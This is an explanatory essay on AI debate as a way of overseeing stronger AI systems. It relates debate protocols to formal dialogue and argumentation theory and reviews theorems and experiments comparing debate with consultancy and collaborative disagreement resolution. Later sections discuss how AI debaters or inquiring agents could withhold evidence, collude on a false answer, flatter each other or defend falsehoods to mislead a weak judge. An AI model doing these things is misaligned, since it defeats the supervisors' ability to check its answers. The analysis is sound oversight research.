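# Designing AI debate protocols with formal dialogue and argumentation theory

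## AI debate and formal dialogue systems

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides which one won. Developers can use the verdict as a training signal, rewarding the winner and penalizing the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) called debate the leading protocol for this kind of supervision but argued for replacing it.

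A formal dialogue system specifies the moves that participants in a regulated conversation may make, the effects of those moves and the possible outcomes. Philosophers began the modern study of such systems around 1970, and computer scientists took it up in the early 1990s. An AI debate is also a regulated conversation, and its designer has to decide who speaks when, what a speaker can be held to, who must prove what, and when the exchange ends. Dialogue theory has definitions for all of these choices and proofs about some of them.

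### Judging work that one cannot check

Much of the training of language models relies on people scoring or comparing outputs, and it pushes the model towards outputs that score well. As Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model merely to sound truthful. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. A supervisor who reads only the finished paper sees few of the choices about data and method behind its conclusions, and retracing them could take as long as doing the project. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Asking the system to justify itself may not help, because humans may be unable to judge the justification either, as *An alignment safety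 case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes.

Irving and colleagues order tasks by what a human supervisor can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success in others they cannot perform, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to spot unaided. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its objection may be just as hard to assess and may contain a mistake that someone would then have to point out. Debate is the limit of this sequence, in which two systems keep answering each other until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

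Researchers usually test whether a second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, the judge sees two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and talks to a single expert, the consultant, who must defend the answer chosen by a coin flip. The two take turns until the judge chooses to stop. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that each round contains as much argument as a round of debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, because the consultant deliberately misleads the judge half the time. In their study, judges were right more often after debates than after consultancies.

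The baseline also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. Some experiments, including those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), add a simpler comparison in which the judge sees the proposed answer but no argument.

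### The debate game of 2018

The debate game of Irving and colleagues has five rules. Both debaters see a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". The debates take place during training. Afterwards, the system can answer without a debate, though it may still simulate one to strengthen its answer.

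The paper illustrates the game with the question of where to go on holiday. The first debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the second, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side sees no statement that could change the judge's mind. The debaters never list all the considerations, such as beaches, temperatures or the merits of Hawaii. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, objections and replies, far too large to show to a person, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was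 better.

What debaters learn to say under these rules depends on the game's equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a given player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium and is called the value of the game. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this fact to simplify the analysis, since a debater can then evaluate an opening answer by the expected payoff it would bring if both sides went on to argue as well as possible.

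Irving and colleagues (2018) base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. They describe the claim as empirical and say it should be tested in each setting. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, criticises their paper for mentioning the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it. This criticism is a little harsh, given the theorem below, but it is fair for debates before a fallible judge.

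The zero-sum reward is meant to keep the debaters from backing up each other's lies, which would benefit both under a shared reward. Developers can't reward both debaters whenever both behave honestly, because they have no definition of honesty that they could check in advance.

### What a weak judge can decide

The theorem in the 2018 paper concerns an idealised judge, an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, which is the usual formal criterion for a feasible computation. Alone, the judge can decide the problems in the class P. If a single AI system can give it a solution to check, it can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With two debaters and a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the length of the question, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the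 class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes NP, and complexity theorists generally believe it is much larger.

The proof follows from an older characterisation of PSPACE. For any yes-or-no problem in the class there is a polynomial-time H such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

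In debate terms, the formula means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ Bob gives, she has a next statement x₂, and so on until H decides in her favour. Alice can therefore force a win if the answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no.

In an example from the paper, two debaters narrow a large dispute to something the judge can check. Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are up to some large number. Alice must state the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half-count is also wrong, and Bob names one that is wrong. Alice must then split that half in the same way.

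Suppose the range runs from 1 to 16, which contains six primes, and Alice says seven. She might assign four to the lower half, which is correct, and three to the upper half, which has only two. Bob picks the upper half. Alice then assigns one prime to 9 to 12 and two to 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. After two more splits, Alice is left claiming, say, that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count Alice split, and then test that one number. For a range from 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, this takes 100 splits, while checking every number would take about 10³⁰ tests.

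Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured how much of the transcript such a judge needs to read. In their construction, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If a circuit of s logic gates can perform the computation, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. These bits identify the gate Bob chose and give Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. They also show that reading a number of bits logarithmic in the input size is enough for every problem that efficient debates can decide.

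Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and that an AI's advantage over people will probably lie more in what it has learned about the world than in raw computation. Other work, such as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), gives guarantees for honest debaters with bounded computing power. Despite these objections, the theorem still supports the modest claim that, in principle, a judge can be far weaker than the debaters and reach correct verdicts, provided that the rules reduce every dispute to a step the judge can check.

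### The elements of a dialogue system

The modern study of dialogue systems probably began with two works that the philosopher Charles Hamblin published in 1970 and 1971. By the time Prakken reviewed the field in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006), researchers had built such systems to model legal procedure, teach argumentation and govern exchanges between software agents. Following Lauri Carlson, Prakken contrasts logic, which defines when a proposition is true, with dialogue systems, which define when an utterance is appropriate. An utterance is appropriate if it furthers the purpose of the dialogue, which in the persuasion dialogues that Prakken reviews is to resolve a conflict of opinion.

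Prakken's specification starts with two languages. The topic language contains the propositions that the participants argue about, such as "the car is safe", and their negations. The communication language contains the moves, each of which combines a proposition with a type of utterance. For example, a participant can claim that the car is safe, ask why it is, or concede that it is. A system may also fix a logic for deciding what follows from what, and a context of background knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant statutes in a legal case.

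The central part of a dialogue system is its protocol, formally a function that takes the context and the dialogue so far and returns the set of legal next moves. The protocol includes turn-taking rules, which determine who may move, and termination rules, which determine when no legal moves remain and the dialogue ends. These two parts are often defined separately. Effect rules specify how each move changes a participant's commitment store, the public record of what that participant has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Outcome rules determine the winner and the loser.

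Prakken distinguishes two kinds of outcome rule. In what he calls pure persuasion, the outcome depends only on the participants' commitments. The proponent of a claim wins when the opponent concedes it, and the opponent wins when the proponent retracts it. In conflict resolution, a participant can lose without conceding, as when a court convicts a defendant who still maintains his innocence. AI debate is a form of conflict resolution because a judge decides the outcome. Both kinds are zero-sum with two participants.

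A dialogue system sets the rules of the game but not the strategy for playing it well, which is a separate subject. Similarly, in AI debate, designers write the rules and the debaters learn their strategies in training.

Six types of move recur across the literature, though their names vary between systems. The replies below follow Prakken's 2006 review and its revised version, *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*.

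| Move | What the speaker does | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|
| claim p | asserts p | why p; claim not-p; concede p |
| why p | challenges p and asks for reasons | p since S; retract p |
| p since S | supports p with the premises S | why or concede, aimed at one of the premises; a counterargument |
| concede p | admits p | none |
| retract p | withdraws p, or declares no commitment to it | none |
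| question p | asks for the other side's opinion on p | claim p; claim not-p; retract p |

### Paul and Olga

Prakken illustrates the moves with a short argument about a car, labelling each move with the speaker's initial and its number in the sequence. Paul *claims* that his car is safe (P1), and Olga asks *why* (O2). Paul answers with a *since* move, giving as his grounds that the car has an airbag (P3). Olga then makes two moves in one turn, *conceding* the airbag (O4) and *claiming* that the car is nevertheless not safe (O5). Paul asks *why* (P6), and Olga answers with a *since* move, giving as her grounds that newspapers have recently reported airbags expanding without cause (O7).

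Paul also makes two moves in one turn. He *concedes* that the newspapers reported this (P8), then uses a *since* move to argue that the reports prove nothing because newspapers are unreliable on technical matters (P9). Instead of replying to that argument, Olga makes a new *since* move, arguing that the car is not safe because its maximum speed is very high (O10). Paul *retracts* his claim (P11). Under the rules of pure persuasion, this ends the dialogue and Olga wins.

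The structure of the argument is easier to see in a tree, where each move is attached to the move it answers, than in the order the two speak. Paul's retraction replies to Olga's first *why*, nine moves earlier. Olga answers his airbag argument twice, first with the argument about newspapers and later with her point about speed. P9 can go unanswered because the argument about speed has made the newspapers irrelevant. A protocol that required an immediate reply to every move, or allowed only one reply to each, would have ruled out this conversation. Conceding the airbag premise did not weaken Olga's position, and she still won.

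### The debate game in the same terms

Research on AI debate and research on formal dialogue systems developed largely separately. The 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" cites work in complexity theory, machine learning and psychology, but none in argumentation theory. It does say that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. Researchers in AI and law had been modelling legal procedure as formal dialogue since the early 1990s.

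Kovařík and Carey were an early exception to the separation between AI debate research and formal dialogue theory. Their model of AI debate includes a communication language, a protocol and a termination condition. They found Prakken's language well suited to their purposes and wrote that commitments "seem critical for the success of debate", but left commitments out of the simple version they analysed. The two fields are still separate. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had people and language models argue under a version of Prakken's 2006 system, but they cite none of the work on debate as an oversight method.

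The table sets out the 2018 game element by element.

| Element | In the 2018 debate game | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Topic language | Questions and answers in ordinary language | When two statements contradict each other |
| Communication language | Short statements of any kind | Types of move |
| Context | The question, plus material that debaters can reveal but not falsify | Which background facts are beyond dispute |
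| Participants | Two debaters and a judge | Which debater is the proponent and which the opponent |
| Protocol | Any short statement is legal at any turn | Reply structure: which earlier statement a new one must answer |
| Turn-taking | Strict alternation, one statement at a time | Nothing |
| Effect rules | None | Commitments: what binds a debater after the opening answer |
| Termination | A fixed limit on the number of statements | Any other end, such as a concession or agreement |
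| Outcome rules | The judge picks the winner; rewards are zero-sum | Burden of proof: who must prove what, and who loses if the question stays open |

Irving and colleagues cover some of these gaps with informal remarks. They want a debater to need to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. They also write that a debater who switches arguments admits defeat. Taken literally, this means Olga would have lost her debate at O10, the move that made Paul give up. They describe a debater resigning when no further statement could change the judge's mind, but none of the five rules provides for resignation. Later experimenters have often dropped the idea. In the standard debate that Jiang and colleagues define, neither side can concede, so every debate runs to the turn limit with the two sides still disagreeing.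 On the burden of proof, Irving and colleagues say the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, but no rule covers the case in which neither side has persuaded the judge of anything.

Commitments affected the results even in the paper's small experiment. Two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to a classifier acting as judge. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of games when the dishonest program had to name its false answer at the start, and 74.4 per cent when it did not.

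These gaps do not affect the PSPACE theorem, because its judge is an algorithm that the designer writes for the specific problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the debaters' messages can be arbitrary strings and that the judge alone enforces the protocol's intended structure. The prime-counting debate is a complete dialogue system whose rules are all built into the judge, H. Alice must give two counts that add up to her last one, and Bob must choose between them. Alice is bound by her earlier figures. The exchange ends at a single number, and testing that number decides who wins.

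With a human judge and free text there is no H, so each rule must be enforced some other way. Kovařík and Carey observe that a program can stop a debater from repeating a string of words, but they leave it to the judge to notice when a debater has only rephrased an old point. Robinson and colleagues used a language model for a similar task, checking whether a new statement is already in the speaker's commitment store.

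## Persuasion dialogues and inquiry dialogues

A designer needs to know what a debate is for before choosing its rules. In work on oversight, Irving and colleagues have two AI systems try to defeat each other in front of a judge, while Jiang and colleagues have them work out together which of their answers is right. Argumentation theory calls the first activity persuasion dialogue and the second inquiry dialogue, and it has formal systems for both.

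### Six types of dialogue

Persuasion and inquiry dialogues are two types in a classification that the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995. They sorted dialogues by the situation that gives rise to them, the participants' shared goal and each participant's own goal. The table paraphrases the scheme as reproduced in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007).

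| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | Each participant's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by talking | Persuade the others |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best terms for oneself |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | More knowledge, and agreement on it | Find a proof or destroy one |
| Deliberation | A need to act | Reach a decision | Influence the decision |
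| Information-seeking | One person's ignorance | Spread knowledge and reveal positions | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
| Eristic dialogue (quarrelling) | Conflict and antagonism | A provisional accommodation | Strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

The dialogue types are models of how conversations ought to go, and Walton points out that a real conversation need not match any of them exactly. It may also shift from one type to another. A group deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor may break off to ask experts whether reactors are safe, which embeds an information-seeking dialogue in a deliberation. Walton and Macagno call this shift licit because the embedded dialogue helps the main one. A shift is illicit when one participant puts its own aim above the shared goal, for example by bargaining while the others think they are discussing the facts.

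Persuasion and inquiry can both concern whether a proposition is true. Persuasion starts from a disagreement, while inquiry starts from an open problem and succeeds only if all participants come to agree. The premises of an inquiry should be better established than its conclusion. Its participants are generally not allowed to take back their commitments, whereas Paul ended his argument with Olga by doing so. Prakken suggests that the zero-sum outcome of two-person persuasion may be its main distinguishing feature.

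Walton and Krabbe class ordinary debate as a mixture of persuasion and quarrelling. Two sides with conflicting views appear before a third party, and each tries to influence both the other side and the third party, under rules loose enough to permit direct attacks. AI debate is closer to a quarrel than ordinary debate is, because the 2018 game rewards debaters for winning in the eyes of the judge and not for changing each other's minds. The game's defenders therefore have to show that its judge is hard to fool.

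### Pure persuasion and conflict resolution

Prakken defines the topics of a persuasion dialogue as the propositions in dispute. Proponents of a topic take a positive view of it, while opponents doubt it but don't have to believe it is false. Anyone else is a third party, whom Prakken assumes to be neutral.

Walton and Krabbe distinguish a dispute, in which one side holds a proposition t and the other holds not-t, from a conflict of contrary opinions, in which the two sides hold different propositions that cannot both be true. The holiday debate between Alice and Bob is a conflict of contrary opinions. Alice is the proponent of Alaska as the best destination and an opponent of Bali, and Bob's roles are reversed. Alice can refute Bob without establishing her own answer, since the best destination might be Hawaii.

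The exact rule for pure persuasion covers any number of participants. Let C(a) be the commitment store of participant a when the dialogue ends. Then:

- the proponents win if and only if t is in C(a) for every proponent and opponent a;
- the opponents win if and only if t is in C(a) for no proponent or opponent a.

The dialogue stops as soon as either condition holds. Prakken classifies every system with a different outcome rule as conflict resolution. Neither condition involves a third party, so a neutral listener does not help decide who wins a pure persuasion dialogue.

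AI debate falls under conflict resolution because a judge decides it. A good reason to use a judge is that training rewards winning, and in pure persuasion a system that never concedes or retracts can never lose. Two such systems would argue indefinitely. A judge ends the argument, but the result then depends on the judge's competence rather than on the participants' willingness to admit that they were wrong. Inquiry also requires that willingness, among many other things.

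### Black and Hunter's inquiry system

Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, designed a system for two software agents that each hold part of the relevant knowledge. They had medicine in mind, where a wrong outcome is dangerous and privacy may prevent the agents from merging their records. They wanted the agents' beliefs and the rules to determine the outcome completely, so that an agent's strategy could not affect it.

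Each agent has a finite set of beliefs. A belief is either a fact, such as "the patient is pregnant", or a rule, such as "if the patient is pregnant, she should not have a mammogram". Each belief is ranked by how much weight it deserves, with 1 the highest rank. A clinical guideline might rank above the result of a small trial. Every belief is open to challenge, and one agent's beliefs may contradict each other.

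An argument is a minimal consistent set of beliefs from which a claim follows, and it is as strong as its weakest belief. One argument attacks another by contradicting its claim or a step toward it. The attack succeeds if the attacking argument is at least as strong as the part it contradicts.

To decide whether to accept an argument, the agents build a dialectical tree with that argument at the root. They place all the arguments that successfully attack a given argument directly beneath it, subject to conditions that prevent circular branches and keep each side's arguments along a branch consistent with one another. The agents then evaluate the tree from the bottom up. An argument stands if there is nothing beneath it or if every argument directly beneath it falls; otherwise it falls. The agents accept the root argument if it stands.

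The system has two kinds of dialogue:

- In an *argument inquiry*, the agents take a rule and look for arguments for its premises, so that together they can build an argument that neither could build alone. They do not ask whether the argument survives attack.
- In a *warrant inquiry*, they take a claim and build the dialectical tree for it, opening argument inquiries along the way when they need them. After the first argument for the claim, an agent may assert an argument only if it changes the tree, which keeps the dialogue on topic.

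Agents have only three moves: open a dialogue, assert an argument and close the dialogue. Asserting an argument adds its supporting beliefs to the speaker's commitment store, and the other agent may then use them in its own arguments. No move removes anything from a store. A dialogue ends when both agents close it in consecutive moves, so either agent can keep it going as long as it has something to add.

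Most dialogue systems leave strategy to the participants, but Black and Hunter supply one. Their exhaustive strategy selects exactly one move at every point:

1. If the agent can build an argument that it may legally assert, from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store, it asserts that argument.
2. Otherwise, if it believes a rule on which it may legally open an argument inquiry, it opens one.
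3. Otherwise, it closes the current dialogue.

If several arguments or rules qualify, an arbitrary numbering fixed in advance decides between them.

### An example with two agents

Black and Hunter give a medical example in which a breast surgeon must decide whether a patient needs a mammogram. One agent holds the patient's record and the other acts for the surgeon. Black and Hunter warn readers not to rely on the example's medical details.

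| Agent | Belief | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's | She has breast pain | 1 |
| Patient's | The pain does not follow her cycle | 1 |
| Patient's | She is pregnant | 2 |
| Surgeon's | Breast pain that does not follow the cycle calls for a mammogram | 3 |
| Surgeon's | Pregnancy rules out a mammogram | 1 |

The surgeon's agent opens a warrant inquiry on the claim that the patient should have a mammogram. The patient's agent has no argument for this and no relevant rule, so it moves to close. The surgeon's agent cannot build an argument yet, but it has a rule that would lead to the claim, so it opens an argument inquiry on that rule. The patient's agent asserts that the patient has pain and, on its next turn, that the pain does not follow her cycle. The surgeon's agent combines these two facts with its rule and asserts the argument for a mammogram. Both agents then close the argument inquiry.

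The surgeon's agent now has an argument to attack, so it opens another argument inquiry, on the rule about pregnancy. The patient's agent asserts that the patient is pregnant, and the surgeon's agent asserts the argument against a mammogram. Neither agent has anything to add, so they close both dialogues. The whole exchange takes 17 moves.

The tree has two arguments. The argument for a mammogram, at the root, has strength 3 because its rule is at level 3. The argument against has strength 2 because of the belief about pregnancy. The attack succeeds and no other argument counters it, so the root argument is defeated. The surgeon's agent proposed the mammogram and supplied the rules on both sides. It then helped defeat its own proposal, as the strategy required.

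### The theorem and its assumptions

Black and Hunter compare the outcome with the conclusion a single agent would reach if it held both agents' beliefs. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the two sets of beliefs, C₁ and C₂ the commitment stores at the end of a warrant inquiry, and T(A, S) the dialectical tree with argument A at its root, built from the beliefs in S. If A is the first argument that either agent asserted for the topic, then

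T(A, C₁ ∪ C₂) = T(A, Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂).

The tree the agents build from their statements is the same as the one they would build by pooling all their beliefs. Argument A therefore stands at the end of the dialogue if and only if it stands given those combined beliefs.

The proof shows that the dialogue's tree and the full tree have the same branches. Every branch of the dialogue's tree is in the full tree because the agents assert only what one of them believes. Conversely, if a branch of the full tree were missing from the dialogue's tree, at least one agent would still have an argument to assert or an inquiry to open, and that agent could not close the dialogue under the strategy. The dialogue must end because the agents have finitely many beliefs and no agent may repeat an assertion or reopen an inquiry on the same rule.

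The result holds however the beliefs are divided between the agents. Earlier systems gave weaker guarantees. One inquiry protocol could end without finding an argument that the agents' combined beliefs supported, and another group's guarantees held only if a single agent could build each argument by itself.

The theorem covers one argument for the topic, the first that an agent asserts. If that argument falls, the outcome is empty, even if a different argument for the same claim would have stood. The theorem also rests on these assumptions:

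- Each agent has finitely many beliefs, and they do not change during the dialogue.
- The beliefs are simple facts and if-then rules, with strengths on a common scale.
- Both agents follow the exhaustive strategy throughout. They assert nothing that they cannot support from their own beliefs and the other's commitments, and they keep back nothing relevant.

Even when all of this holds, success is measured against the agents' combined beliefs, which may be false. Black and Hunter note that pooling beliefs is the ideal only if the agents are equally expert. If a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, it may be better to ignore the student's beliefs altogether. A supervisor could use the theorem to find out what two AI systems jointly believe, which is useful if the supervisor already has grounds to trust those beliefs.

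Researchers still build inquiry systems for settings where trust is reasonable. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents one for medical experts, human or artificial, and reports a user evaluation of a prototype. The experts do not lose by changing their minds, and the discussion cannot end while any of them objects. In the paper's example, a psychologist diagnoses depression and an endocrinologist suggests hypothyroidism, citing the patient's dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. The psychologist comes to agree but, when the others try to close the discussion, refuses until they have considered a further hormone test.

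### Debate against collaborative disagreement resolution

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a cooperative exchange also works better for a weak judge. Their protocol, disagreement resolution, draws on human mediation and resembles inquiry, though it starts from a disagreement. Two expert models give different answers to a question. On each turn, each expert reads the other's latest reasoning, lists every specific point of conflict and states which side has the stronger case on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports its confidence. The exchange stops when the experts agree, or after five turns. The judge then sees their final answers and reasoning, and may overrule them even if they agree.

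In the debate condition, each expert defended its original answer for five rounds. In one baseline, double consultancy, the judge read five turns of argument from each expert, who wrote without seeing the other's arguments. In the other baseline, the judge answered alone.

The questions came from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice problems: GPQA, which covers biology, physics and chemistry; SuperGPQA, which spans 285 graduate disciplines; and Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept only the questions that exactly one of the two experts answered correctly. This left 367 questions for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 253 for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

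| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger expert's first answer, with no judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, expert pair and question set, and in eight of them the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Debate did about as well as picking one of the two experts at random.

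The other rows make the result less impressive. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better reading two independent cases than reading the result of a collaboration, by about 20 points on Humanity's Last Exam. A judge who always followed the stronger expert would have beaten every protocol when averaged over both pairs. To check whether the difference in strength between the experts explained their result, Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, but they report no figures for double consultancy on these questions.

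The judge had almost no effect on the outcome. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the experts reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed dialogues, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. One expert was right at the start of every dialogue, so whenever the experts agreed on a wrong answer, one of them had given up a correct one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. Their figures imply that the judge made 229 errors, at least 215 of which came from agreement traps.

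The experts also did not always switch answers for good reasons. GPT-4o, the weaker expert, switched on about 86 per cent of its turns, 50 per cent from wrong to right and 36 per cent from right to wrong. It seems to have adopted whatever answer it had just read, whereas the conclusions of Black and Hunter's agents depend only on the arguments.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that cooperation beats debate for sufficiently weak judges if the experts are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The theorem measures calibration by β, the mean squared difference between an expert's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if its answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Each expert errs with probability at most 4β, so both are right with probability at least 1 − 8β. This lower bound falls to zero when β reaches 0.125. Weighting the published scores by how often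 each kind of move occurred gives a β of roughly 0.25 for all four models, the same as an expert that always reports 50 per cent confidence, so the theorem doesn't explain the experimental result.

A simpler explanation is that the judges were too weak to decide the debates. In another comparison, with GPT-4o and Claude as experts, disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, and debate led by about 3 points with stronger ones. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show what models would learn from training with either protocol. Other experiments compare debate with its baselines under different conditions, and their results vary.

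### Can inquiry survive withholding and collusion?

In the mammogram example, one agent can defeat the inquiry by asserting nothing. Suppose the patient's agent wants the mammogram to go ahead. When the surgeon's agent opens the inquiry about pregnancy, the patient's agent closes it without asserting anything. The surgeon's agent has a rule but no fact to apply it to, so it closes as well. The tree contains only the argument for a mammogram, so that argument stands.

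Every move in this shortened dialogue is legal, because Black and Hunter's protocol always permits an agent to close. An observer can check compliance with the protocol from the transcript, but checking compliance with the strategy requires access to the agents' private beliefs. Detecting invented evidence also requires that access, and only the strategy forbids it. Black and Hunter say that their system closely resembles Prakken's for persuasion, and that only the participants' strategies make one an inquiry and the other a persuasion dialogue. A designer of AI oversight can write the protocol, but the systems acquire their strategies through training. Instructing two systems to inquire does not ensure that they will. A system that uses the form of an inquiry to push its own answer makes what Walton and Macagno would call an illicit shift.

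Jiang and colleagues assume that their experts generally follow instructions, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. Disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable to me. If two systems settle on a false answer under that protocol, neither has a reason to object, and the judge in the experiment accepted nearly every agreement it saw. In a zero-sum debate, a debater has a reason to challenge the other's falsehood because doing so could win it the debate, provided that training has made it try to win.

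In the experiment that came closest to testing strategic behaviour, one expert was told to flatter the other and reach agreement quickly. Accuracy on 126 GPQA questions barely changed, moving from 67.5 to at most 68.3 per cent. This is mildly reassuring about flattery, but it provides little evidence about deception because neither expert was given a false answer to defend.

Competition helps against withholding only when the opponent also has the missing information. A rival that knew about the pregnancy would have a strong reason to mention it, but if only the patient's agent knows, making the surgeon's agent hostile won't bring it to light. Debate designs that give both sides the same material are less vulnerable to this problem. Game-theoretic models of argument directly address whether debaters have an incentive to withhold information.

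### Does persuasion force one side to defend a falsehood?

Unlike lawyers or competitive debaters, the debaters in Irving and colleagues' game choose their own answers, so no system earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. Irving and colleagues were anticipating the usual complaint about debate, that when two systems must argue for opposing answers, at least one has to argue for something false. If both debaters choose the same answer, they have no conflict of opinion about it, and the exchange is not a persuasion dialogue on that topic.

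Experiments usually fix the sides anyway. Irving and colleagues did so in their experiment with handwritten digits because they wanted to know whether an honest player would win. If an honest player can beat any liar, a system trained to play well should end up honest. Fixing the sides is reasonable in such a test, but in training it would reward one system for making a false answer convincing, which free choice was supposed to prevent.

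Free choice only partly solves the problem, because the debaters choose only once. A debater that discovers its mistake on the third turn loses if it changes its answer, so it has an incentive to keep defending it. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to identify the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, from 3 + 3, and had to defend it for five rounds. It never produced a solution that used 6. It offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out one of the sevens, and in the fourth round it admitted that Claude's solution was valid but complained that it involved fractions. In an inquiry, GPT-4o could have stopped defending 6 at that point.

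The judge got that question right, and the transcript suggests this was because GPT-4o's persistence gave Claude several chances to show that the alternative did not work. Fixed sides also keep the correct answer available to the judge whenever one debater starts with it. In the agreement traps, that answer had disappeared by the time the judge decided. The debate judges could always choose it but did so only about half the time.

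A designer can combine types of dialogue in one protocol. Walton and Krabbe allow one type to be embedded in another, and Black and Hunter's framework is designed to nest dialogues. Two systems could first narrow their disagreement by inquiry and then argue opposing sides of whatever remained. If they agreed on everything, the protocol could appoint one of them, or a third system, to argue against their shared answer before the judge accepted it. This would again require a system to defend something it may believe to be false, but only after the inquiry, and the judge would know that the objector had been assigned its position. Jiang and colleagues did not test such a protocol.

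## Argument graphs and what it means to win

A participant wins a pure persuasion dialogue when the other side gives in, and wins an AI debate when the judge chooses them. A third method, from argumentation theory, is to record which arguments attack which and work out from that record which ones survive. Black and Hunter's agents did this with a tree. Most of the theory uses a more general structure, the abstract argumentation framework, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. This framework, or argument graph, is a set of arguments together with a relation of attack between them. The calculation uses nothing else about the arguments, such as their wording or who put them forward.

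### Kinds of attack

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) distinguishes three ways to defeat an argument. A rebutting argument has a conclusion that contradicts the target's. An undercutting argument denies that the target's premises support its conclusion. A premise attack denies one of the premises.

Paul and Olga's quarrel about the car contains the first two kinds of attack. Her argument from the newspaper reports rebuts his claim that the car is safe, and his reply that newspapers are unreliable undercuts her argument. An undercutting attack goes in one direction, while arguments that rebut each other attack in both, because their conclusions contradict each other. If one of the rebutting arguments is stronger, only its attack succeeds.

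The table adds two arguments, E and F, to the four in the original quarrel. It assumes that Olga's arguments against the car's safety are stronger than Paul's argument from the airbag, and that E and F are equally strong.

| | Argument | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A | The car is safe, since it has an airbag | B, D |
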